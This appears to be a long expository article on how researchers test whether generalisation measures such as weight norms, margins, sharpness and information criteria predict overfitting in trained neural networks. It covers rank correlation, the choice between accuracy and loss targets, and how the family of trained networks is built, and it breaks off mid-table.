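# Testing whether a generalisation measure predicts overfitting across trained neural networks

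## Generalisation measures and how they are tested

Generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data outside its training set. A neural network can classify every training example correctly and still make many mistakes on new ones, which is called overfitting. A generalisation measure, or complexity measure, is a number computed only from a trained network and its training data that is meant to be higher for networks that generalise worse. There are dozens of these measures, some derived from theorems and others from observation. Researchers usually test one by training many networks and checking whether it ranks them in the same order as their performance on new data.

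Most of this research uses image classifiers. These networks pass an image through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights. The last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible label. The network predicts the label with the highest logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Training error is the share of training examples the network misclassifies. Test error is the share of new examples it misclassifies, which researchers estimate on a test set kept aside from training.

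Training minimises cross-entropy, which is smoother than error. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The negative logarithm is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Test loss is the average cross-entropy on new examples. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the loss but not the predicted labels, so error and loss can rank the same two networks differently.

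The generalisation gap is how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. It can be measured as test error minus training error (the error gap) or as test loss minus training loss (the loss gap). *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) ranks networks by the error gap, while *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss gap.

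Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training. They include the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), the width (units or channels per layer) and the depth (number of layers). Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples (overparametrisation), and they often reach zero training error (interpolation). The error gap then equals the test error. Many different sets of weights interpolate the same data, and some generalise much better than others even though all have zero training error.

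### The main families of measures

The oldest generalisation measures are counts, such as parameter count and VC dimension. A network's parameter count is its number of weights, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that networks of that architecture can label in every possible way. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the VC dimension grows roughly as depth times parameter count. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, explain why these counts are not enough. One architecture can fit real labels and random labels equally well, so its count cannot show which trained network will generalise. Counts can also rank networks in the wrong order. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the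 training data, yet networks with more units had lower test error.

Norms measure how large the weights are. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. A common way to get one number for a whole network is to multiply the squared norms of all its layers. To calculate the path norm, one multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adds up these products, and takes the square root. The path norm is attractive because it stays the same under rescaling that doesn't affect the network's outputs. For example, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves both the outputs and the path norm unchanged, though this reparametrisation may greatly change the sum of all squared weights.

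The output margin of an example is the logit of the correct label minus the highest other logit. Jiang and colleagues take the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set, γ, and use 1/γ² as a measure, so networks with large margins get low values. Neyshabur and colleagues divide weight norms by the margin. They point out that after interpolation, cross-entropy can approach zero only if the logits grow without limit, and the weights grow with them, so a norm alone mostly reflects how long the network was trained.

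Sharpness is the rise in training loss when the weights move slightly. One version takes the worst small perturbation, another averages over random noise, and adaptive versions scale each perturbation to the size of the weight. PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory that bounds the average error of a randomly perturbed network, joins sharpness to a norm. In the simplest form that Neyshabur and colleagues give, with high probability

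error of the perturbed network on new data ≤ training error + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ)) / m]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights, σ the size of the noise, m the number of training examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. More noise shrinks the last term but raises the sharpness term, so neither term is very informative without the other.

### Why the bounds do not settle the matter

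A theorem that bounds test error in terms of some measure may not show that the measure matters, because the bound is often too large to be informative. Jiang and colleagues wrote out a VC-based bound for convolutional networks with all its constants. For a ten-layer network with a million weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), their formula gives an upper limit of about 20 million on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The PAC-Bayes formula above gives a smaller limit, but it is still too large. With the same number of images, a squared norm of 1,000 and noise of 0.1 per weight, its last term alone is about 4. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds still often predict error rates above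 100% for deep networks.

Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a small randomised network on handwritten digits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first for large language models, obtained in 2024 using extreme compression. In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang's *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gave bounds for billion-parameter models that they had fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. They restricted the fine-tuning to an update as small as a single trainable number, and the resulting models were on average 14,796 times more compressible than ordinary fine-tuned models. Such a guarantee covers only the compressed model, an objection that *Non-vacuous Generalization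 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises to earlier work on language models. A margin of several points is also too coarse to rank networks whose test errors differ by one or two points.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that better mathematics will not remove the problem in general. It studies uniformly tight bounds, which stay close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution of data. The result covers any estimate of the error that depends only on the training set, the trained network and the class of networks it belongs to. If the class has a large VC dimension d and the training set holds at most d/2 examples, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the paper's construction.

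An example with two labels shows why. Suppose a network is trained on half of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it fits that half perfectly. Its error over all d inputs is zero if the true labels of the other half match its predictions, and about 1/4 if those labels are coin flips. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the estimate is also the same and must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Knowing the training algorithm does not solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that learns certain rich sets of problems well cannot have a bound that is tight on all distributions.

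Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's practical importance is debatable. Scholars dispute which published bounds it covers, and one can deny that uniform tightness is worth wanting. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a measure such as sharpness is a good guide for the networks that ordinary gradient descent produces from random starting weights, on the kinds of data people actually use. A validation set (examples held back to estimate performance) would give the error directly, but Gastpar and colleagues set it aside because it offers little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

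Another approach is to add the measure to the training objective and see whether the networks improve. Jiang and colleagues distrust this test for two reasons. The extra term can make optimisation harder, so a failure may mean only that the optimiser did not reduce the measure. Training may also already keep the measure low without the extra term, in which case adding it changes nothing even if the measure matters. Success is ambiguous too, because a penalty can improve training without ranking a large collection of networks correctly. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, often improves test performance, but Cheng and colleagues point out that rescaling the layers can change that sum without changing the network's function.

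That leaves correlation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recommend reading even the proven bounds this way, as diagnostics for comparing networks.

### A minimal test

Suppose a researcher trains four networks on the same images with four different learning rates, and stops each one at the same low training loss. The common stopping point matters. Without it some networks fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can predict the gap. The researcher then computes a measure for each network, say a product of squared spectral norms, and estimates the error gap on a test set. The invented results are these:

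| Network | Measure | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6% |
| B | 100 | 9% |
| C | 1,000 | 8% |
| D | 100,000 | 11% |

Kendall's τ is the share of network pairs that both columns rank the same way minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. Ties count towards neither share. Four networks make six pairs. The network with the higher measure also has the larger gap in every pair except B–C, where it has the smaller gap, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. τ would be 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for a complete reversal, and zero on average for an unrelated measure.

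Four networks are too few to support a conclusion. Of the 24 possible orders, four score 0.67 or higher, so a measure with no connection to the gap would do this well one time in six. Real studies are larger. Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained more than 10,000 networks. *Flatness After All?* (2025) is a recent example of the basic design. It covers three small architectures and three image datasets, with several learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and training-set sizes. It reports a τ of 0.84 for a measure that roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves.

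Researchers use ranks because the values of a measure have no natural unit. Neyshabur and colleagues observe that taking the logarithm or the square of a positive measure gives an equivalent notion of complexity. A fair score should therefore not depend on which version is used. Pearson correlation does depend on it. In the table, it is 0.80 for the raw measure and 0.89 for its logarithm, while τ is 0.67 for both. Ranks are also unaffected by the huge constants in the bounds, provided the constants are the same for every network. However, τ ignores the size of a difference. The pair B–C counts as much as A–D, even though B and C are one percentage point apart, which may be within the noise of retraining.

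Whether a measure passes this test can depend on the target quantity, the family of trained networks, and which hyperparameters are left uncontrolled. The target is either accuracy or loss, and a measure that tracks the overall size of the logits may rank networks well by test loss but poorly by test error.

The family is the set of networks in the comparison. Neyshabur and colleagues produced networks of varying quality by mixing randomly labelled images into the training data, and norms tracked the resulting test errors. Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from such artificial families may not carry over to ordinary training. Results also vary among ordinary families. Cheng and colleagues took pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a lower weight norm than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger loss gap. For one version of sharpness, this happened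 in 3–6% of pairs within each of four CIFAR-10 settings, and in 29.9% once they pooled different architectures. Averages can also hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that each of 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of hyperparameters.

Hyperparameters that vary across the networks can also confound the test if they aren't accounted for. If a higher learning rate lowers both the measure and the generalisation gap, the two will correlate even when neither affects the other. Mixup, a training recipe that blends pairs of images and their labels, shifts both the gap and the scale of the measures, so *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports correlations for each training recipe separately. Among the networks trained with mixup, sharper ones tended to have smaller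 gaps, although sharper networks are expected to have larger ones.

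## Whether to predict accuracy or loss

Researchers compare generalisation measures with test error, test loss, the error gap or the loss gap. A measure can rank a set of networks well by one of these targets and badly, or even in reverse order, by another.

Some experimental designs make the choice of target less important. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* trained all its networks to the same cross-entropy, which was low enough for interpolation, so its results for the error gap also apply to test error. Because the networks share a training loss, test loss is the loss gap plus a constant, and results for one loss target also apply to the other. Error and loss can still disagree, so the choice between them remains.

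### Gaps and test performance

When training errors differ, the error gap does not reliably show which network is the better classifier. Suppose network A has 0% training error and 10% test error, and network B has 8% and 15%. The gap is 10 points for A and 7 for B. A measure that ranks the gaps correctly gives A the worse score, although A makes fewer mistakes on new data. In the extreme case, a network that always outputs the same label has a gap of about zero.

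*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) explains that even with the training errors known, such a ranking does not show which model has the lower test error. It shows only that A's gap is larger than B's. A has the lower test error if the difference between the gaps is less than 8 points, and B does if it is more.

Yang and colleagues studied translation, where networks usually cannot fit all of their training data. They trained 360 transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, width, depth and amount of training data (160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs). Instead of accuracy, they used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human reference translations, and they defined the gap as training BLEU minus test BLEU. Within each training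 run, they correlated 28 measures with both test BLEU and the gap across epochs (passes through the training data).

Most of the measures built from norms, margins and PAC-Bayes bounds rose with the gap, as intended. They did not predict test BLEU well, and many norms had the wrong sign, rising as the translations improved. This can happen whenever training BLEU climbs faster than test BLEU, because the gap then widens as the network gets better. Reversing the sign of the measure would not always fix this, since earlier studies of image classifiers, as Yang and colleagues note, found strong correlations in the opposite direction.

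Another set of measures predicted test BLEU better. They describe the shape of the distribution of a weight matrix's squared singular values. According to the theory behind them, training makes the upper tail of this distribution heavier, and networks with heavier tails perform better. However, their better prediction of BLEU depended on reasonable training settings. When Yang and colleagues added networks with very high learning rates, the trend over all networks could run opposite to the trend within each group of networks. Changing the depth from four to eight layers also barely affected BLEU, so there was little variation across depths to predict.

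### How the size of the logits separates loss from error

Error and loss can give different results even when every network fits its training data perfectly. With two possible labels and an output margin of m, the softmax gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test examples correctly, each with margin 2, and gets one wrong, with margin −2. Each correct example has a loss of 0.127 and the wrong one has a loss of 2.127, so the test loss is about 0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 5 changes the margins to 10 and −10. The loss on each correct example falls almost to zero, but the loss on the wrong one rises to about 10, so the test loss rises to about 1.00 while the error stays at 10%. A different network with margins of 1 and −1 has twice the error, 20%, but its test loss is 0.51, lower than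 the rescaled network's.

The loss gap also behaves differently. The table is based on the assumption that each network classifies all its training examples correctly, with margins the same size as on the test set.

| Network | Size of margins | Test error | Test loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Logits multiplied by 5 | 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Less accurate | 1 | 20% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

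A wrong example with margin −m has a loss exactly m higher than a correct one with margin m, so the loss gap here is the error rate times the size of the margins. The original network and the less accurate one therefore have equal loss gaps. If a family of networks differs mainly in logit scale, a measure that depends on that scale can have a high τ with either loss target and no correlation with error.

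*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) describes cross-entropy as a mixture of classification error and calibration error. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. Temperature scaling can improve calibration by multiplying all the logits by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this method to remove differences in confidence that can hide other trends between models.

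In the example, the best margin size is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 at 10% error and ln 4 ≈ 1.4 at 20% error. After temperature scaling, the original and rescaled networks both have a test loss of 0.33 and the less accurate one has 0.50, so ranking by loss now gives the same order as ranking by error. The two rankings may not agree in real networks, whose margins vary from example to example, but temperature scaling still removes the part of the disagreement caused by overall scale.

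### What training after interpolation does to the measures

After interpolation, ordinary training keeps lowering the training loss by increasing the logit scale. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed this effect in a 110-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) trained on CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes). When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose again, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Ranking snapshots from that later period by test accuracy therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by test loss.

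Hyperparameters can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues found that greater width and depth could reduce classification error while making calibration worse, and that increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy peaked. Researchers commonly vary these settings to produce a family of networks, so such a family may contain many pairs in which the network with the lower error has the higher loss.

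Larger logits also make the training loss look flatter. With two labels, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. Raising the margin from 2 to 10 reduces this curvature from 0.105 to about 0.000045. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact formula for the curvature of a convolutional layer, and the formula contains the same factor. The curvature therefore approaches zero as p approaches 1, whether or not the network generalises.

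Adaptive sharpness, which perturbs large weights more than small ones, only partly offsets this. In the example, perturbations five times as large multiply the sharpness by about 25, but it is still roughly 90 times lower than before the logits grew. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that both adaptive sharpness and cross-entropy keep falling towards zero after training error has reached zero, so they also test a version of adaptive sharpness that normalises the logits.

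Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used the same reasoning to predict that weight decay would make networks sharper, because smaller weights keep the logits small and the curvature high. Granziol measured sharpness from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its Frobenius norm summarises the curvature in all directions.

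The prediction held in every architecture Granziol tried. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, increasing the weight decay across three settings raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.0% and then 94.1%, while the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 14.2 and then 15.8. A 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 had 77.4% validation accuracy with weight decay and 73.1% without it. The network with weight decay was also sharper, with a Frobenius norm about 60 times as large.

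Sharpness still fails to predict overfitting in these comparisons when the target is loss instead of accuracy. In a nine-layer convolutional network, weight decay reduced the loss gap from 1.89 to 1.57 while doubling the Frobenius norm. This fits the logit-scale example, in which larger logits lower the sharpness and raise the loss gap. Granziol compared only two or three strengths of weight decay per architecture, so these counterexamples do not show how often sharpness fails.

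Margin measures also change with scale. The inverse squared margin that Jiang and colleagues use falls from 0.25 to 0.01 when the margin grows from 2 to 10, which wrongly suggests better generalisation. Dividing a product of weight norms by the margin avoids this problem, because multiplying the last layer's weights by five multiplies both the product and the margin by five. The ratio therefore suits test error, but it cannot detect a difference in test loss that comes from scale alone.

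### Test loss after normalising the weights

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, removed the scale from the networks themselves. They first produced networks with almost the same training loss but different test performance. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with some labels shuffled, then for 80 epochs with the correct labels. From each run they kept the snapshot whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All the snapshots had zero training error, but those first trained with more shuffled labels had higher test error. Starting from larger random weights had a similar effect.

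They then divided each layer's weights by the layer's Frobenius norm. In their ReLU networks this divides all the logits by the same number, so the predicted labels do not change. Before this step, test loss had no apparent relationship to training loss. Afterwards, the points on a plot of one against the other lay almost exactly on a straight line. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the line had a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of 0.38, and it explained 99.98% of the variance in test loss. A similar experiment on handwritten digits gave a slope of 1.01. Test error also rose fairly steadily with the normalised loss, so for these networks the normalised training loss is itself a good generalisation measure.

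Liao and colleagues also concluded that classical bounds are surprisingly tight for normalised networks, because the normalised training and test losses are so close. But these losses would be close even if the network generalised badly. In the experiments on handwritten digits, normalisation reduced the average top logit from about 61 to 0.027. With logits so near zero, the network gives each of the ten labels a probability of about 1/10, and every loss is close to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the loss of random guessing. If the correct logit is 0.027 and the others are zero, the loss is 2.28. A network that produced these logits on all its training data and guessed at random on new data would have a loss gap of only about 0.02.

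Liao and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels. The networks reached zero training error but performed at chance on test data. After normalisation, their training and test losses were nearly equal, even though the error gap was about 90 percentage points, as large as it can be with ten classes.

When logits are this small, cross-entropy is almost exactly ln 10 minus the correct logit's lead over the average logit. The straight line therefore still shows that the average lead on the training set predicts the average lead on the test set. However, each experiment covered only one architecture, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that a lower normalised loss means a lower test error.

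### Which target each theory concerns

A measure that comes from a theorem has a natural target, the quantity in the theorem. For Takeuchi's information criterion, published in 1976, that quantity is the loss gap:

expected loss gap ≈ (1/N) Tr(H⁻¹C)

Here N is the number of training examples and H is the Hessian of the expected loss on new data. C is the average, over examples, of the gradient multiplied by its transpose, so its diagonal holds the average squared gradient for each weight. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

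The formula arises because the weights that minimise the loss on a training sample differ from the ideal weights, which minimise the expected loss. The distance between them grows with C, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples, and shrinks as the curvature H increases. At the trained weights, the expected loss is above its minimum by Tr(H⁻¹C)/2N on average. The training loss is lower there than at the ideal weights by the same average amount. These two differences add up to the average loss gap, Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

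With a single weight, the formula reduces to C/(HN). If C stays the same, greater curvature H means a smaller gap, which is the opposite of the usual claim that sharper minima have larger gaps. If the model can represent the true probabilities exactly, H equals C and the gap is the number of weights divided by N. This special case is Akaike's information criterion.

Unlike most measures, the criterion has the same units as the loss, so one can add it to the training loss to estimate the test loss. It is a much weaker guide to error. Suppose the network in the logit-scale example has one weight, which multiplies inputs of equal size. Multiplying the logits by 5 barely changes C on the test examples but divides H by about 2,300, so the ratio C/H rises from 0.86 to about 2,200 while the error stays at 10%. On the training examples, which the network classifies correctly, C shrinks even faster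 than H, and the ratio falls from 0.14 to 0.00005. Once a network interpolates, the criterion can therefore move in opposite directions depending on whether one estimates it on training or test data.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization and generalization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) used images of 7 × 7 pixels and networks small enough for exact calculation. Its main experiments computed H and C from test data, and the criterion followed the loss gap closely across five architectures and three datasets. The trace of the Hessian alone, also computed from test data, did much worse.

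In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more than 5,000 networks, covering 15 combinations of 12 architectures and four datasets. They show that the criterion's assumptions hold in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where a network is so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its weights during training. Ordinary networks violate these assumptions, for instance because many different sets of weights give the same outputs.

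The target was the absolute difference between training and test loss. Naganuma and colleagues estimated the criterion from validation data. An exact calculation would need about 200 terabytes of memory even for ResNet-8, a small residual network, so they used approximations. The simplest is the trace of C divided by the trace of the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix equals H for ReLU networks with cross-entropy. This version gave the following results for the non-linear networks without shortcuts and the residual networks.

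| Network | Dataset | Weights per training example | τ with the loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| 2 layers | Shrunken digits | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 6 layers | Digits | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.86 |
| Simple convolutional | Digits | 269 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16 (16-layer convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |

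Naganuma and colleagues use the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of closeness to the NTK regime, and conclude that the criterion works near that regime and fails outside it. The table supports this only in part, because although the correlation is negative for the two smallest networks, it does not rise steadily with the ratio above 2.5. Approximation error also explains some of the failure. Inverting the full Fisher matrix changes τ from −0.31 to 0.38 for the two-layer network, but leaves it at about −0.43 for the three-layer network.

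The large networks used neither batch normalisation (a common step that rescales a layer's outputs during training) nor data augmentation, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training. Naganuma and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues of more than 40 measures, in which information criteria often had almost no predictive power on ordinary test data. Because the criterion came from validation examples, the high correlations do not show that one can predict the loss gap without held-out data.

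The local learning coefficient is another measure whose theory concerns loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume of the region around a minimum where the expected loss is within ε of its value at the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume is usually proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for the loss w₁² + w₂² and 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, which is much flatter near zero. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights work almost equally well. In classical models λ is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much lower.

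The link to prediction comes from Bayesian statistics, which averages over many possible weights instead of choosing one set. For n training examples, the total log loss of such an average, when it predicts the examples one after another, is approximately

n × (training loss at the minimum) + λ ln n

Adding one more example increases the second term by about λ/n, which is the expected extra loss on that example compared with the best weights nearby. With λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.02. The result applies to the log loss of predictions averaged over weights. It does not directly give the test loss of one trained network, and it does not predict test error.

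Lau and colleagues nevertheless compare the coefficient with test accuracy. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (momentum carries part of each weight update into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though most training losses fell to almost zero. This is encouraging, but the theory does not explain why the coefficient should track accuracy. They also estimate the coefficient from the average rise in training loss around the trained weights, so large logits may distort it just as they distort sharpness.

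Margin bounds concern classification error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* gives the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to have the smallest weights for which every training example has a margin of at least 1. The norm of those weights gives a bound on the classifier's error, because a small norm means that the boundary between the classes lies far from the data. Doubling the weights after training doubles the norm but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the norm is informative only because training minimised it while keeping every margin at least 1.

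A bound on loss implies only a weak bound on error. With two labels, every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the error is at most the test loss divided by 0.69. For the network with 10% error and a test loss of 0.33, this gives a limit of 47%. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises the limit to 144%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

### Choosing a target

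Test error is the best target when the purpose is to choose a classifier and only its predicted labels matter. However, networks with similar test errors are hard to rank, because an error of 10% on 10,000 test images has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. A measure may also predict test error well only because it reflects how closely each network fits its training data, which training error measures directly.

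The error gap removes that second problem and matches the form of many theorems, so it is a reasonable target for research on overfitting. But it can favour networks that have learned little, which is why Yang and colleagues prefer test performance when the aim is to select a model.

Test loss is better when people use the probabilities themselves. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis system that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Loss also reflects small changes in every prediction, though a few confident mistakes can dominate it, as the single wrong example does in the rescaled network. The loss gap is the right target for testing Takeuchi's criterion, but it is sensitive to how long training continued after interpolation.

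Reporting several targets takes little extra work, because all four can be computed from the same logits, as can the test loss after temperature scaling. Comparing them can help explain a result. If a measure ranks networks well by test loss before temperature scaling but not after, it was probably tracking the logit scale. If it ranks them well by error gap but badly by test error, differences in training error are responsible. Researchers should still name a main target in advance, because with four targets and dozens of measures, some high correlations will appear by chance.

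## How the choice of trained networks changes the correlation

The same measure can have a different τ, or even one of the opposite sign, in a different family of trained networks. For example, Jiang and colleagues measured how far each network's weights had moved from their starting values. This distance had a τ of −0.26 with the error gap on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), although the hyperparameter settings were the same. On both datasets, the correlation was positive when only depth changed and negative when only one of the other six hyperparameters changed. The overall sign probably flipped because depth correlates more strongly with the gap on SVHN (τ = −0.62) than on CIFAR-10 (τ = −0.36).

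### A family of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained a full grid of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (share of outputs randomly set to zero during training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Optimiser (rule for updating the weights) | Gradient descent with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
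| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 with momentum; 0.0001, 0.00032, 0.001 with Adam or RMSProp |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (highest value 0.0003 with RMSProp) |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |

Training the whole grid five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN produced more than 10,000 networks. The scores varied little across the five repeats.

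A full grid includes every combination of hyperparameter values equally often, so researchers can compare networks that differ in a single setting. It also gives combinations that practitioners would be unlikely to choose as much weight as any other, so the overall τ depends partly on which values the researchers included.

### Stopping at the same training loss

Each network trained until its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. With a fixed number of epochs, networks that learned faster would have ended with a lower cross-entropy.

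An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a network passes through these three stages:

| Stage | Training error | Test error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Middle | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Late | 0% | 11% | 11 points |

The generalisation gap grows as training error falls, even though the network is getting better. If a slow network stops at an early stage of training and a faster one reaches a late stage, their training losses alone can rank their gaps. Any measure that partly reflects training loss would then seem to predict generalisation. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-entropy could be very predictive when the number of iterations or epochs was fixed. They point out that the networks in DEMOGEN, an earlier collection, were not all at the same training loss.

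They used loss instead of training error as the stopping criterion because error fluctuates more during training and cannot distinguish networks once it reaches zero. Stopping every network at the same loss also limits differences in logit scale. With two labels and the same margin on every training example, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of about 4.6. Real margins vary between examples, so networks with equal losses can still differ in scale, but much less than they might if training stopped after a fixed number of epochs.

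The training losses did not match exactly because Jiang and colleagues estimated them from 100 random batches. Checking the loss on the whole training set after every update would have taken too much computation. The final losses clustered around 0.01, with a long tail. These small differences still had a τ of 0.149 with the generalisation gap, about twice the 0.073 of one of the weight norms they tested. The average τ was 0.44 when only batch size varied and −0.40 when only dropout varied, so the overall figure understates how much information about the gap remained in the training loss.

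Jiang and colleagues discarded networks that could not reach the target loss. This keeps poorly fitted networks out of the comparison, but it can also unbalance the hyperparameter grid. For example, if networks with both strong dropout and high weight decay often miss the target, the remaining networks with strong dropout will tend to have low weight decay. The effect should be small here because fewer than 5% of the networks missed the target.

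Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, matched networks more closely by estimating each one's test error and sharpness at a training loss of 0.0006. They measured sharpness by the average size of the gradient, which tends to shrink as the loss falls, so unequal losses would have distorted the comparison. For each training run, they took the checkpoints (saved copies of the network) just before and just after the loss crossed 0.0006 and interpolated between them, using a weighted average of their test errors and of their sharpness values.

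For example, if the two checkpoints have losses of 0.0008 and 0.0005, the target lies two-thirds of the way from the earlier to the later. Test errors of 6.0% and 5.7% would then give an interpolated error of 5.8%. This method needs no exact stopping point, but it gives estimates for a network that nobody has evaluated. The estimates are reliable only if error and sharpness change smoothly between the checkpoints.

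### Data augmentation and batch normalisation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, such as flipped or cropped versions. Jiang and colleagues left it out because networks trained with it often could not reach a loss of 0.01. These networks also tended to generalise better, so in a family of networks trained with and without augmentation, a measure that reflects training loss could rank many pairs correctly just by separating the two groups. Leaving augmentation out avoids this problem but makes the family less like the image classifiers people use in practice.

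All the networks used batch normalisation, because Jiang and colleagues found it crucial for reaching a low loss reliably. It subtracts the mean from each channel's output, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and offset. The preceding weights can therefore be rescaled without changing the final output. If they are multiplied by ten, the standard deviation also grows tenfold and the two changes cancel. However, the sum of the squared weights grows a hundredfold, and a weight perturbation of fixed size has less effect on the loss.

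Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalisation into the weights before computing any measure. Folding multiplies each weight by the learned multiplier and divides it by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.5 with a multiplier of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. If the original weight and the standard deviation are both ten times larger, the result is still 5 × 3/20 = 0.75. Two networks that differ only in this arbitrary scale therefore get the same value for every measure. Folding does not remove the effect of other reparametrisations, such as shifting scale from one ReLU layer to the next.

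### How spread and noise limit τ

Even a good measure will have a low τ if the networks generalise almost equally well, because small errors then put many pairs in the wrong order. To show how hard their family of networks was to rank, Jiang and colleagues used a noisy oracle, an artificial measure equal to the true gap plus random noise. Its τ was 0.714 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and 0.438 when the standard deviation was 5 points.

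A simple model reproduces these numbers. If the gaps follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation ε, then

expected τ = (2/π) × arctan(s/ε)

The table compares this formula's values with the reported values. The reported values for 1 and 10 points of noise come from a separate calculation in the paper's appendix.

| Noise (percentage points) | Reported τ | Formula, s = 4.1 points | Formula, s = 1 point |
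|---|---|---|---|
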